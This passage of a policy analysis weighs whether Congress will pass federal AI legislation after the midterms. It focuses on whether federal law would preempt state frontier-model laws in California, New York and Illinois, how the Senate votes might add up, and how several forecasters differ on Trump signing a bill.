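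### Preemption as the price

Trump would have less reason to veto an AI bill if it preempted state AI laws. Preemption is the main thing he wants from Congress on AI, and his December 2025 executive order couldn't achieve it by itself.

The order hasn't stopped the states, which were "increasingly" regulating AI six months later, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). State lawmakers had dropped some broader plans, such as holding developers accountable for biased systems, and were writing narrower laws about children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes.

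Three laws on frontier models are at stake:

- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report a safety incident.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
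- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large developers will need an independent audit every year, which no other state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

So far, a company can comply with differing state laws by following the strictest rule everywhere. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, it also satisfies California. The industry worries more about later laws, because two states could impose requirements that no single model can meet, and each new legislature can add more. Preemption therefore becomes more valuable to the companies with every year that Congress doesn't pass a federal law.

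Republicans have tried to preempt state AI laws without making concessions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the defense bill failed five months later. If Democrats control both chambers, Republicans can get preemption only by offering something in exchange.

Democrats disagree about what preemption is worth. Many consider the FRONTIER Act a nonstarter because of its preemption provisions, and Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who went on to draft the SAFE AI Act, both said they disliked it for that reason. Cantwell's framework doesn't discuss preemption at all. Adam Thierer, a longtime critic of technology regulation, replied that there would be no compromise until she got "serious" about it. The Democratic frontier bills of December all leave stronger state laws in place. This may be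 a matter of principle or an opening negotiating position, since Democrats who planned to concede preemption in a deal would have no reason to offer it in a first draft.

The reluctance makes sense, because developers would face weaker rules than before if Congress replaced the Illinois audit with a federal duty to publish a safety plan. Preemption would be easier to justify in exchange for a federal system of compulsory tests with the power to block releases, which none of the three states could easily build. Congress could also limit preemption to state rules on catastrophic risk, to a few years, or to cases where the federal rule is at least as strict.

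The trade would make it easier to get 60 votes in the Senate. If preemption brought in 15 Republicans, Democrats could lose 11 of their own senators, perhaps including Sanders and El-Sayed, and still reach 60. Schumer might not like to pass a major law over the objections of his party's left, but he could.

### What the forecasters expect

Reuters gave any AI legislation "steep odds" while Trump is in office. In the same story, Mills said the probability was "much higher than people anticipate". Neither gave a figure, so they may not disagree by much. For example, a 20% chance would be steep odds, but also much higher than anticipated if people expected 5%.

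*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) is also cautious. Smith expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. Burgat is more pessimistic and sees little room in Congress for bipartisan legislation of any kind.

Hashim makes the boldest prediction. He expects an approval law in early 2027 that would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act and preempt less. On October 9, he was still writing that nothing would pass unless Democrats could persuade some Republicans, which he called "much easier said than done", but the size of the Democratic victory changed his mind.

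He treats passage by Congress and Trump's signature as separate steps, so his forecast conflicts with Reuters less than it seems to. He is fairly confident that Congress will pass a law but says only that Trump "could" sign it. He thinks a signature is possible because Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers who led him to defeat, and because AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

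The second reason already has some support, since the companies have accepted auditors and several of their chief executives have called for regulation. The first has less support. Trump's actions since September have made oversight somewhat stricter but kept it voluntary and under his own control.

Hashim also expects the defeat to embolden Republicans against Trump. It may embolden some, especially senators who don't face voters again until 2030. But the House Republicans who kept their seats in such a bad year mostly represent very Republican districts, so they have the most to lose by crossing him, because a primary challenger threatens them more than a Democrat does.

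The bill Hashim describes would also give Trump two reasons to veto it. It would include more of the model approval that Sacks and his allies most dislike and less of the preemption that Trump most wants. Those terms would please Democrats, but passing the bill in the spring of 2027 would be harder still, because they will have had little time to bargain and will have no annual defense bill to attach it to.

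Narrower AI bills are more likely to pass. Irwin and colleagues describe a group of Democrats who want to start with the "low hanging fruit", such as applying California's and New York's disclosure rules nationwide or restricting addictive features aimed at children. In September, Thune was open to a Senate vote on a version of the Ratepayer Protection Act, a House bill meant to keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity costs. Republicans and the White House wanted to show voters that they had dealt with that problem, and Schumer has made it one of his priorities.
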